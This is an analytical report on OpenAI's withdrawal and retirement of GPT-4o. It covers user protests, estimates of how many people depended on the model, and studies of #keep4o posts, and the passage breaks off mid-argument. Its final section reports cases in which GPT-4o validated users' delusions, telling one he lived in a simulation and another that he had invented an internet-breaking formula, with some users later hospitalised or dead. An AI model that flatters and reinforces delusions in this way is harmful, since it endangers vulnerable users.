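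OpenAI also probably lacked good data on cancellations when Altman made his promise, since some customers did not have GPT-5 yet. Turley told Heath that the data "might not actually show" how power users felt. Heath then asked why the company would pay to run an old model if its numbers were healthy. Turley answered that OpenAI wanted to build for power users as well as average ones, and that making decisions on short-term metrics usually ruined a product. His answer fits the timing, because on Friday morning OpenAI had thousands of comments to read and very little other evidence, though an executive would have good reason to prefer this explanation to admitting a fear of losing money. Executives may well have feared cancellations that they could not yet measure, and their decision to restore the model only for paying customers suggests that they did.

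The router's failure is better documented, since Altman admitted it the next day. It made users angrier about the launch, because people who asked hard questions were apparently getting answers from a model meant for easy ones. But it doesn't explain the return of GPT-4o very well. OpenAI was already repairing the router when Altman made his promise, and could have asked users to wait a few days for the repair before judging GPT-5. The failure also wouldn't have made much difference to users who wanted a friendly chat, because a working router would probably have sent them to the fast model anyway, and they disliked that model's manner.

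OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back quickly because it had never switched the model off. It was still serving GPT-4o to developers and to customers on the more expensive plans, so the return required only more capacity and a change to the Plus menu, with no retraining or new safety review. If OpenAI had shut the model down everywhere, it would have had to find machines for it during a shortage.

OpenAI was evidently willing to restore old models only if they were not too expensive to run. GPT-4.5 disappeared from the Plus plan on the same day as GPT-4o and also had admirers, but OpenAI did not give it back to Plus users because, as Altman put it, "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. GPT-4.5 probably had fewer defenders too, so cost may not be the only reason OpenAI treated the two models differently.

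Altman and Turley both described being surprised by how users reacted. Altman told reporters at the dinner that the company had assumed just about everyone would be happy with a better model. He himself had "not an ounce" of grief for GPT-4o. Turley said the strength of people's attachment had "recalibrated" him.

OpenAI already knew something about users' attachment. Altman had written that the company had been tracking it closely for about a year. According to Turley, the surprise was that people were attached to one particular model more than to ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI had expected their affection to carry over to GPT-5, especially since Turley thought it had already dealt with much of the criticism of GPT-4o's personality.

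In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a Plus subscriber claimed that they had raised the issue before the launch and that the company had assured them in writing in June 2025 that GPT-4o would remain available after GPT-5. Nobody has verified this account. If it is accurate, someone at OpenAI either expected a different launch plan or gave the assurance without checking.

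OpenAI did not expect the protest, which explains why it removed GPT-4o so abruptly and why its executives were ready to call the decision a mistake within days. Surprise alone does not explain the reversal, since a company can be surprised by its customers and still refuse them. But OpenAI had little to gain by refusing, because the model was already running, no announced safety policy prevented its return, and the product could stay simple for everyone else if GPT-4o was a menu option for 20 million subscribers. With so little to lose by bringing the model back, OpenAI did not need proof that the protest was hurting its business.

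### Complaints that arrived together

The protest is not a reliable measure of how much people loved GPT-4o, because Plus subscribers who opened ChatGPT on 7 August met several changes at once. GPT-4o was gone, and so was the ability to choose most other models. The new default was more reserved, the limits on reasoning were tight, and the router did not work for part of the day. Any of these could have prompted someone to write "bring back 4o", which was the simplest way to ask for everything to be as it was the day before.

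While collecting reactions to the launch, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that it was often unclear whether people were judging GPT-5 itself, the router or the reasoning model. Many of the things they complained about also changed within days, so comments about "GPT-5" from Thursday and the following Tuesday might describe quite different experiences.

Even experts could only guess at what the router was doing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies such systems, told Goldman he believed it sometimes sent parts of the same question to different models, which could produce small contradictions in the answer, but he could not confirm this. Users knew even less, because ChatGPT did not show which model had answered them. A user who got a curt reply could not tell whether GPT-5 always answered that way or the router had picked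 an unsuitable model.

The motives also overlap within single complaints. A Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and said that the change affected their ability to work. The complaint was about work, but the quality they missed was emotional. Classifying it as only workflow or only attachment would leave out part of the complaint, and later studies of posts from these days face the same problem.

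OpenAI's remedies do not help separate the causes of the anger, because they also came together, and if the anger faded afterwards, it is impossible to tell which change was responsible. Between Friday and Tuesday, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, repaired the router, raised the limits and gave users more control over GPT-5. It also promised a warmer personality, which followed on 15 August.

Pro subscribers are the closest thing to a comparison group. They kept GPT-4o but were exposed to the same new system, so their complaints could indicate how much of the anger GPT-5 would have caused without the removal. However, reporters that week did not sort complaints by plan. The comparison may also be unreliable. Turley had said that Pro users never lost GPT-4o, but in January 2026 OpenAI counted them among the users whose feedback had persuaded it to bring the model back.

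## How many people depended on GPT-4o?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people depended on GPT-4o, and OpenAI may not know either. Hundreds of millions of people used the model while it was the default. In January 2026, probably several hundred thousand still chose it on a given day, or roughly 1% of those who could. The available studies provide only weak evidence of how many of them would be worse off without it.

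### From users to choosers

Most people who used GPT-4o before August 2025 had never chosen it, because few ChatGPT users changed the default model. Altman wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that before GPT-5, 7% of Plus users and fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day.

After August 2025, people had to pay for GPT-4o and select it, so using it became better evidence that they preferred it. OpenAI published one figure from this period. On 29 January 2026, when it announced the model's final retirement, OpenAI wrote that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

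OpenAI did not say which users the 0.1% was a share of. It usually reports weekly users, and 0.1% of the roughly 800 million it had in late 2025 is 800,000 people. But a count of people who choose a model each day would more naturally be a share of daily users, a smaller group. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts daily users at an estimated 100 million, which gives 100,000 people.

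That estimate looks low, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people a day were already using ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the 0.1% could amount to "hundreds of thousands of people", which seems the safest reading.

| What "users" might mean | Size of the group | 0.1% of it |
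| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users, late February 2026 | 900 million | 900,000 |
| Weekly users, late 2025 | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Daily users, if half of the 800 million came each day | 400 million | 400,000 |
| Daily users, lowest estimate | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Paying users only | 59 million | 59,000 |

Rounding adds more uncertainty. Any share from 0.05% to 0.15% would round to 0.1%, so even if the base was 800 million, the number of daily users could be between 400,000 and 1.2 million. A daily count also misses people who didn't use GPT-4o that day. If the typical user chose it every other day, the total number of users was about twice the daily figure.

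### The share among people who could choose it

Most ChatGPT users could not choose GPT-4o in January 2026 because they were on the free plan. Subscribers to Go, a cheaper paid plan that costs $8 a month in the United States, could not choose it either. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, that plan does not include older models.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gives totals for 27 February, two weeks after the retirement: more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. It does not separate Go subscribers from the rest, but forecasts that OpenAI made at the start of the year allow a rough estimate. According to The Information's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, the company expected Go to grow about 36 times, to 112 million subscribers, and Plus to shrink by 80%, to about 9 million. Working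 backwards:

- Go: 112 million ÷ 36 ≈ 3 million
- Plus: 9 million ÷ 0.2 = 45 million

OpenAI also expected Pro to double and still make up less than 1% of the total, so Pro can have had at most about 600,000 subscribers. The three plans add up to a little under 49 million subscribers, which fits the later figure of more than 50 million.

Excluding Go subscribers but including business users, about 55 million people could have selected GPT-4o. The true number was probably somewhat lower, because older models appear in some workplaces only if someone has turned them on, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Business, Enterprise, and Edu users*.

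If 800,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, they were about 1.5% of the paying customers who could. If the number was 400,000, they were about 0.7%. Both shares are small, though several times higher than 0.1%. Some of the customers who did not choose GPT-4o on a given day did not open ChatGPT at all that day.

### Did the conditions keep the figure down?

Campaigners argued that the 0.1% figure understated demand for GPT-4o. According to 量子位, a petition launched on 2 February 2026 objected that free users could not choose the model, and that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 for months, so they had to switch back by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported that users had to find GPT-4o in a submenu for each new chat.

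The paywall certainly lowered the 0.1% figure, because about 93% of weekly users could not choose GPT-4o without subscribing. If all users had been as likely to choose it as subscribers were, about 12 million would have done so each day. That estimate is surely too high, because anyone who cared about the model had a reason to subscribe. But some people who cared could not afford $20 a month, and the 0.1% excludes them.

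The effect of automatic switching on the total depends on what OpenAI counted. If it counted selections, as the word "choosing" suggests, the total still included people who picked GPT-4o but got some answers from another model. But this switching, or routing, may also have driven people away. In the *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), 97% of the former GPT-4o users who had left ChatGPT gave routing as a reason, and 80% called it the main one. Duchesne and Xu belong to the #keep4o campaign and recruited respondents through its hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence about everyone who left, but they do show that routing mattered to some.

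The menu added a few clicks, which probably put off people who slightly preferred GPT-4o's writing more than people who regarded it as a partner. Altman reported that within days of the GPT-5 launch, when ChatGPT began choosing reasoning models automatically, daily use of those models rose from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus users. This suggests that small obstacles had kept many people from using models already available to them.

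This supports the campaigners' claim that low use does not prove that people don't care about a model. It also weakens any argument based on GPT-4o's popularity before August 2025, because being the default increased its use, just as the router later increased the use of reasoning models.

The objections are mostly fair if the 0.1% is meant to show how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, but they are weaker if it is meant to show how many depended on it, because people who depended on it had the strongest reasons to pay and to keep switching back. Some people who chose it each day must also have done so out of habit or taste, and could have managed without it.

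### How many people were attached to ChatGPT?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) also estimated that 0.15% of the people active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The estimate was for ChatGPT as a whole, not GPT-4o in particular.

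To get this figure, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide for telling healthy use from worrying use, and outside mental health experts reviewed it. Worrying use includes an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations for signs of such use.

Detecting something so rare is difficult. OpenAI compared it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimate, but invented ones can illustrate the problem. Suppose that 0.1% of users are attached in this sense, and that the system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. Among 800 million people, it would correctly flag 640,000, miss 160,000 and wrongly flag about 560,000. The total flagged would be 1.2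 million, the same as OpenAI's estimate, but nearly half of them would be flagged wrongly. OpenAI warned that its numbers might change materially as its methods improved.

The 1.2 million people were not necessarily attached to GPT-4o. GPT-5 had been the default for more than two months when OpenAI published the estimate, and most users could not choose another model. If attached users were spread evenly across free and paid plans, about 80,000 of them could have selected GPT-4o. The real number was probably higher, since people attached to a chatbot have more reason to pay for it, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown by plan or model.

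The definition also leaves out many people who might miss GPT-4o badly but show no sign of neglecting friends or obligations, such as a novelist who has built a working routine around the model, or someone with a full social life who enjoys a nightly chat with it. The 0.15% estimate covers one worrying kind of attachment and excludes most people who rely on the model for practical tasks.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

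OpenAI had begun studying emotional use a year earlier, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey of users that received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. The other 2,333 came from a random sample of that mode's users.

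The survey asked people whether they would be upset if they lost access to ChatGPT for a while or if its "personality" changed significantly, both of which happened nine months later to people attached to GPT-4o. Both groups of respondents appeared sensitive to such changes, the power users slightly more so. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. This suggests that people can dislike a change of personality without thinking of the chatbot as a companion, so the number of companion users may be a poor guide to how many people will object to a new model.

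The researchers also used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional use in more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never showed a given sign. The top tenth showed signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The survey cannot show how common attachment was among ChatGPT users in general, because respondents chose to take part and all of them used voice. People seem to prefer voice for emotional conversations, and most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

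The second part of the project was an experiment with GPT-4o. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen), which made nine groups. Of 2,539 people who signed up, 981 finished.

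Emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 after the first week on a scale from 1 to 5 that includes distress at being separated from the chatbot. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. When time spent was equal, voice users were less dependent than text users.

Fang and colleagues found that, among heavy users, those who discussed impersonal topics became more dependent on the chatbot than those who could talk about anything. They suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving rather than for comfort.

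The researchers did not control how long people used ChatGPT, so the link with heavy use does not prove that heavy use caused the problems. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The link was also modest. In Phang and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation. No group in the experiment went without a chatbot or used a different model, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o made people more dependent than another model would have.

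The study was also far too small to count unusually attached users. If they make up 0.15% of all users, a random group of 981 would include one or two of them on average, with a 23% chance of including none. Four weeks of assigned use is also very different from the year or more that some users had spent with GPT-4o by August 2025.

### How many people would removal harm?

Duchesne and Xu came closest to asking this directly in a December 2025 survey of 645 people, most of them current or former GPT-4o users. Of 362 GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 236 described the model as a significant or essential aid. Most of those who had looked for a replacement said no other model was adequate.

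These answers show that at least a couple of hundred people considered GPT-4o important to coping with a disability, but not how common such people were, because the survey reached mostly those who were already upset. The researchers also told respondents that their answers would support advocacy, which may have encouraged them to describe the harm more strongly. And the respondents were predicting how they would feel. Even for the follow-up survey, sent in early February 2026, the researchers stopped including responses a week before the model disappeared.

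Petitions measure dependence no better. More than 20,000 people had signed petitions to save GPT-4o by the week of its retirement, according to the Wall Street Journal. By October 2026 the largest petition had 23,930 signatures, 量子位 reported. That equals about 3% of the 800,000 people who chose the model each day. But anyone could sign in a minute without depending on the model, and many people who did depend on it may never have heard of the campaign.

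Suppose that a quarter of the 800,000 people who chose GPT-4o each day would have suffered a serious loss, such as months of lost work or something like a bereavement. That would be 200,000 people, but only one in 4,000 weekly users. If a company tested a new model on 100,000 randomly chosen users, the test would include only about 25 of these people, and the average satisfaction score would barely move even if all 25 were miserable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had more than a billion active users, so the same share would now be more than 250,000 people.

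These figures don't measure how many people were worse off after losing GPT-4o, or for how long. OpenAI could partly answer this from its own records by checking how many of the people who chose GPT-4o in January 2026 had switched models, cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT by the spring. To learn how they were doing, it would have needed to survey them before and after the retirement.

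## What did the protesters object to?

People who posted under the hashtag #keep4o mostly objected to losing a model they felt close to and to OpenAI taking it away without asking them. Far fewer wrote about damage to their work. Over the eight months to March 2026, they demanded explanations and accountability from OpenAI about as often as they explicitly demanded the model's return. The three studies that have counted these complaints are good evidence about the campaign, but much weaker evidence about the far larger number of GPT-4o users who never posted about it.

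### The first week

Lai collected 1,482 public English-language posts on X, from 381 accounts, that contained #keep4o and were posted from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it with whichever of ten codes applied, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get more work done. About 13% of the posts (192) showed instrumental dependence (relying on the model as a tool), and 27% (402) showed relational attachment (a bond with it). Both appeared in 93 posts (6%), nearly half of those that showed instrumental dependence.

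Some users complained that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable on complex tasks. Others disliked its manner. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote. "A lot of smart people are assholes." Another mourned Hugh, their "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid", and regretted not getting to say goodbye. Still others objected to the decision itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate.

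The 13% figure for instrumental dependence is less reliable than it looks because most of it comes from a code called "personal relevance". That code covers people who felt the model gave them confidence, validated them or understood them, which seems closer to attachment than to disrupted work. At most 56 posts, under 4%, had a code for productivity or decision-making.

The two coders also often disagreed about personal relevance. The first applied it to 143 posts and the second to about 64, and they disagreed on 127, so both applied it to only about 40. The published totals match the first coder's alone, although Lai writes that a post counts only if both coders gave it the code. Under that rule, instrumental dependence would appear in at most 5% of posts. Attachment would also appear in fewer posts, but the companionship code alone would still cover about 215, or 15%. Attachment was therefore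 the more common theme by either count.

These are shares of posts, not of people. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and the most active account wrote 79 posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. The posts were also written at different stages. OpenAI promised on 8 August to bring the model back, and all paying users had it again by 12 August, so some people posted to say thank you while others were still demanding its return.

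### Whether the loss of choice fuelled the protest

Lai also asked why private disappointment became a public campaign about users' rights. Lai's proposed answer draws on reactance, a psychological term for the motivation to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of the research, the theory assumes that people innately desire autonomy. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* describes the usual signs of reactance as anger and negative thoughts about whoever imposed the restriction, and notes that researchers have used the theory to explain resistance to compulsory technology.

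Reactance can occur even when the new product is better. Someone whom OpenAI moves to GPT-5 loses the option of keeping GPT-4o, even if they would have chosen GPT-5 themselves. A good reason for the restriction may not prevent the reaction. In an experiment reported in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, legitimate and illegitimate restrictions aroused similar amounts of reactance, although people's heart rates differed.

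If reactance contributed to the protests in August 2025, people who described a loss of choice should have been more likely to demand rights, especially if they said that OpenAI had forced the change on them. Lai tested this with a program that searched each post for listed words and phrases. The program scored each post from 0 to 3 for wording about lost choice, then checked it for the language of rights, such as "democracy" or "user control", and separately for the language of grief and betrayal.

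| Wording about lost choice | Example | Posts | Posts with rights claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None or implicit (0–1) | "suddenly changed" | 1,410 | 210 | 14.9% |
| Explicit (2) | "no option" | 41 | 6 | 14.6% |
| Coercive (3) | "forced" | 31 | 16 | 51.6% |
| Explicit and coercive together (2–3) | | 72 | 22 | 30.6% |

The main result is that rights claims were about twice as common in posts with explicit or coercive wording. They appeared in 22 of those 72 posts (30.6%) and in 14.9% of the rest, a ratio of 2.05 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97). Grief and betrayal showed no clear link with the same wording. That ratio was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), so the true difference could be in either direction.

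The doubling comes entirely from the 31 posts with coercive wording, which account for 16 of the 22 rights claims. The 41 posts with explicit but milder wording were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. Lai notes this pattern but treats it as suggestive because the groups are so small. The underlying rate of rights claims could plausibly be about 35% to 68% for posts with coercive wording and 7% to 28% for those with milder wording, so the study may have been too small to detect a link between milder wording and rights claims. Even these ranges assume that the posts are independent, which is doubtful because a few people wrote so many of them.

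Another problem is that a post containing "removed without consent" could count as both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, because the phrase is an example of coercive wording and "consent" is an example of rights language. Lai intended the word lists to be separate and does not report how many posts matched both in this way. If six of the 16 did, leaving them out would reduce the rate for coercive wording to 10 in 25, or 40%, which is still well above 14.9% but based on an even smaller group.

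The lists also missed most of the posts they were meant to find. The two researchers had rated every post by hand for lost choice, and the program flagged only 12% of those they considered explicit or coercive. The researchers had given lower ratings to about 30 of the 72 posts it did flag. A test using their own ratings would have had more than four times as many posts to work with and would have been more convincing.

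The accuracy figures in Lai's appendix imply that the researchers, rating by hand, found some loss of choice in about 45% of all the posts and an explicit or coercive loss in about 23%. The larger figure includes posts that complained only of a sudden change without warning. Complaints about how OpenAI made the change were therefore probably more common in that first week than expressions of attachment, which appeared in 27% of posts.

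This supports the idea that people minded having no choice, but it does not show that the lack of choice turned their grief into a campaign. All the posts were about the same removal, and the study compares different ways of describing it. Someone who already thinks about technology companies in political terms might write both "forced" and "rights" without either idea leading to the other. In the abstract, Lai calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst", a stronger claim than the test can support. Lai more or less acknowledges this in the methods section by promising only associations.

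### Why people protested instead of leaving

Unhappy customers can take their business elsewhere or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in a 1970 book, and both Lai and Wu use his terms. People are more likely to protest when leaving is difficult and they have few other ways to influence a decision.

For some GPT-4o users, switching to another service would not have solved the problem. A person who thinks of a companion as a set of memories and habits can try to recreate it elsewhere, but Lai found that protesters usually described GPT-4o as a unique character that existed only inside OpenAI's product. If they were right, they could get it back only by persuading OpenAI to restore it. Many complained to the company directly. Of the 598 posts that were replies, 231 were to Sam Altman and 60 to OpenAI's account.

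Wu's larger study of the campaign found a similar pattern. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o or how to switch to them. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, users argued that nothing else could adequately replace it.

This is a plausible account of how committed protesters saw their situation, but the scarcity of posts about leaving is poor evidence for it. People used #keep4o to protest, so those who quietly moved to Claude or Gemini had little reason to post under it and would be missing from both studies, however many of them there were. Some attached users did leave, including Brandie, the Texas teacher who moved her companion to Claude.

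Users also faced a less stark choice between exit and voice than the theory might suggest. They could both cancel their subscription and complain, and a threat to cancel gives a complaint more force. In August, complaining was the obvious first step because it took a minute and was free. OpenAI gave way within about a day, before most people had to decide whether to leave.

### Eight months of demands

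Wu collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu wrote detailed rules for classifying them and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, apply the rules. The model rated 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify.

About 40% of those posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes. Each post could have up to two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

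| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

As in Lai's sample, posts mentioned relationships more often than practical help. Of the posts that mentioned personal help or a shared working history, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. For these users, working with GPT-4o for months, on a novel for example, may have helped make it feel like a friend.

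Slightly under half of the posts, 48%, made a specific claim about what OpenAI should do or should not have done.

| Claim | Share of posts that made a claim |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI should explain itself or accept responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising users and their relationships with AI | 13% |
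| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Make the transition fairer | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term | 4% |
| Pay compensation or offer another specific remedy | 1% |

A post counted as demanding accountability only if it called for something OpenAI owed its users, such as notice, an explanation, an answer to their concerns or an apology. General anger at the company did not count. Few posts, just 311, asked for a refund or a similar remedy.

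Wu's rules probably undercount demands for access, so the results don't show that the campaigners cared more about accountability than about getting GPT-4o back. Every post in the collection contained "keep4o", but the hashtag alone did not count as a demand for access. Someone who wrote only "OpenAI owes us an explanation #keep4o" would count as demanding accountability and not access, though they presumably wanted both. An announcement that someone was cancelling a subscription did not count as a claim either.

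The totals also combine several disputes. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, so the totals reflect the August 2025 protest less than their starting date suggests. The objections to interference with the model's behaviour were partly about the routing of sensitive conversations, which began only in September.

Some protesters objected to how OpenAI treated them. During the GPT-5 launch broadcast, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. In November, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Wu describes such remarks as part of the controversy, which helps to explain why about one in eight of the posts that made a claim objected to users being treated as addicted, deluded or otherwise illegitimate.

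Wu's results fit Lai's finding that complaints about choice went with talk of rights more than with grief. Half of the posts that demanded more user control gave rights or fairness as a reason, and only 11% cited trust or a relationship. Among posts that asked for access to GPT-4o, 25% gave each reason. But some of the overlap between user-control demands and rights reasons is almost inevitable, because the coding definitions of both include choice and consent. The word "consent" in Lai's lists creates much the same problem.

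Wu has not finished checking the AI's coding. So far, five AI models and one human researcher have recoded only the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. Agreement between the researcher and the majority of the models, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.52 for personal help to 0.80 for the lack of a replacement, which is acceptable for broad patterns. Wu has not yet reported a comparable check of the claims, so the small difference between 46% and 42% means little. The gap between either figure and the 1% who wanted compensation is far too big to be a coding error.

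### Japanese and English reactions

The campaign was international from the start. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared reactions in 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" as well as the protest hashtag, and assigned each post to one of six categories.

Emotional attachment was the main category for 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%). The odds of a post expressing attachment were almost six times as high in Japanese as in English. The English posts included more insults, more criticism of OpenAI as a company and many more jokes and memes that did not fit a category. Complaints about performance were rare in both languages (7% in English and 1% in Japanese).

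Naito kept to the first 48 hours because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 without saying so, and later posts might have been reactions to a different model. This was sensible, but the sample is very small. Naito defends its size by noting that no new kinds of attachment appeared after about 120 posts. This suggests that the study found the main kinds of complaint, but it doesn't make the percentages reliable. The paper also gives no rule for selecting the 150 posts from all those that matched the search.

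The coding may have exaggerated the difference between the Japanese and English posts. Naito and GPT-5 each classified the posts, and Naito settled their disagreements. Ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. The two coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, so the paper's reported kappa of 0.82 is the raw agreement rate. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.70. Even if 15 of the 58 Japanese attachment posts belonged elsewhere, the Japanese share would be 58%, well above the English figure. The difference within this sample is probably real, though somewhat smaller than it appears.

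More speculatively, Naito attributes the difference between the Japanese and English posts to culture, citing research finding that people in East Asia tend to define themselves through their relationships more than people in the West do. The study identified posters only by the language they wrote in and did not measure how they saw themselves. Japanese and English speakers may also use X for different purposes, or different kinds of people may have posted first in each language.

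Naito argues that attachment makes people less willing to accept mandatory changes to a model, so developers and regulators can easily intervene only for a limited time. This may be true, but the study did not measure what people would accept. None of its six categories is about regulation, and no regulator had ordered the removal. The posts show that many people were upset when a company replaced a product without giving a safety reason. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask attached and unattached users whether they would accept the removal of a model for a stated reason, such as evidence that it was harming people.

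### What the hashtag leaves out

All three studies found more attachment than practical reliance, despite using different samples and definitions. This is reasonably strong evidence about what people posted on X, but it doesn't show that most people who missed GPT-4o were attached to it, because people who missed it for different reasons may not have been equally likely to post.

The hashtag probably overrepresents people who were attached to the model compared with those who relied on it for practical tasks. Someone grieving for a companion has more reason to join a campaign than someone who has to rewrite a few prompts. OpenAI had also left GPT-4o available to developers and many business customers in August, so some of the people who relied on it most for work had nothing to protest about yet. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who miss the model, 900 used it for work and 100 saw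 it as a friend. If 1% of the first group and 18% of the second post about it, the hashtag will contain nine people who lost a tool and 18 who lost a friend. Attachment will seem twice as common as practical reliance, roughly the ratio in Lai's study, when it is one-ninth as common.

A bigger sample does not solve this problem. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of two decades of social media research, warns that researchers with large datasets still have to specify whose behaviour they are observing. Wu's dataset has about 40 times as many posts as Lai's, but people who were indifferent to the change, or preferred GPT-5, are no more likely to have used the hashtag. The 6,270 accounts equal less than 1% of the 800,000 people who may have been choosing GPT-4o each day in January 2026.

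Reddit provides a partial check, because people who aren't campaigning for anything also post in its ChatGPT forums. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares 7,588 posts from roughly the six weeks before GPT-5's release with 9,106 from the six weeks after it. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, the largest increase for any OpenAI model since GPT-3.5. Complaints that performance had declined rose the most, by 9.3 points. Frustration about removed features rose by 6.8 points, while the share of posts classed as "personal companion" fell by 4.1 points.

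Reddit users seem to have complained mainly that the product had got worse. But the contrast with X is probably less sharp than these figures suggest. Rahimzadeh and colleagues analysed only posts that mentioned a single model, which would exclude posts saying that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. Their categories also overlap, and some people who complained about removed features were describing the loss of a companion. The researchers add that Reddit users tend to be more technical than ordinary users, so the posts don't represent the wider public either.

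Findings also depend on which Reddit forum is studied. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 17% of the community's discussions were about coping with model updates and loss. Members wrote about grief and how to preserve a companion's personality when the model changed. Some noticed their companion's personality drifting even when the model had officially stayed the same.

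People may also say different things in a campaign than in private. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companion users, one participant recalled the shock of August 2025 and said GPT-5 had no compassion or warmth. But when asked about their concerns, the same person put their own emotional dependence on ChatGPT first. "I am not blind," they said. "I see that I am." A campaigner tired of hearing that GPT-4o's users were addicted would have had good reason to leave that out.

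## Was GPT-4o more harmful than the models that replaced it?

GPT-4o was probably more dangerous than GPT-5 for people in a mental health crisis. The best evidence comes from tests that compared how the models handled such situations, although few of them covered long conversations, which is a large gap. The cases of users who died or lost touch with reality after long conversations with ChatGPT are better known, but they show how badly GPT-4o could behave, not whether it behaved worse than its successors. Nobody has measured how many people GPT-4o helped.

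### Case reports and the base-rate problem

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In the spring and summer of 2025, some users came back every day and talked to the chatbot for hours. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

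By February 2026 the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots. Most involved GPT-4o, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima.

Chat logs record what the model wrote, so cases like these can be good evidence that GPT-4o sometimes encouraged a delusion. They are weaker evidence that the encouragement caused the crisis. Someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because they are already ill.

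They are even weaker evidence that GPT-4o was worse than other models, because so many people used it. A March 2025 report, cited in a plaintiffs' motion that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), found that about 72% of people who used chatbots had used ChatGPT. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, so it would appear in most cases of chatbot-related delusion even if every chatbot were equally risky.

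Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o accounted for 70% of all chatbot use while these cases were building up. How risky it was compared with other chatbots then depends on what "most" means:

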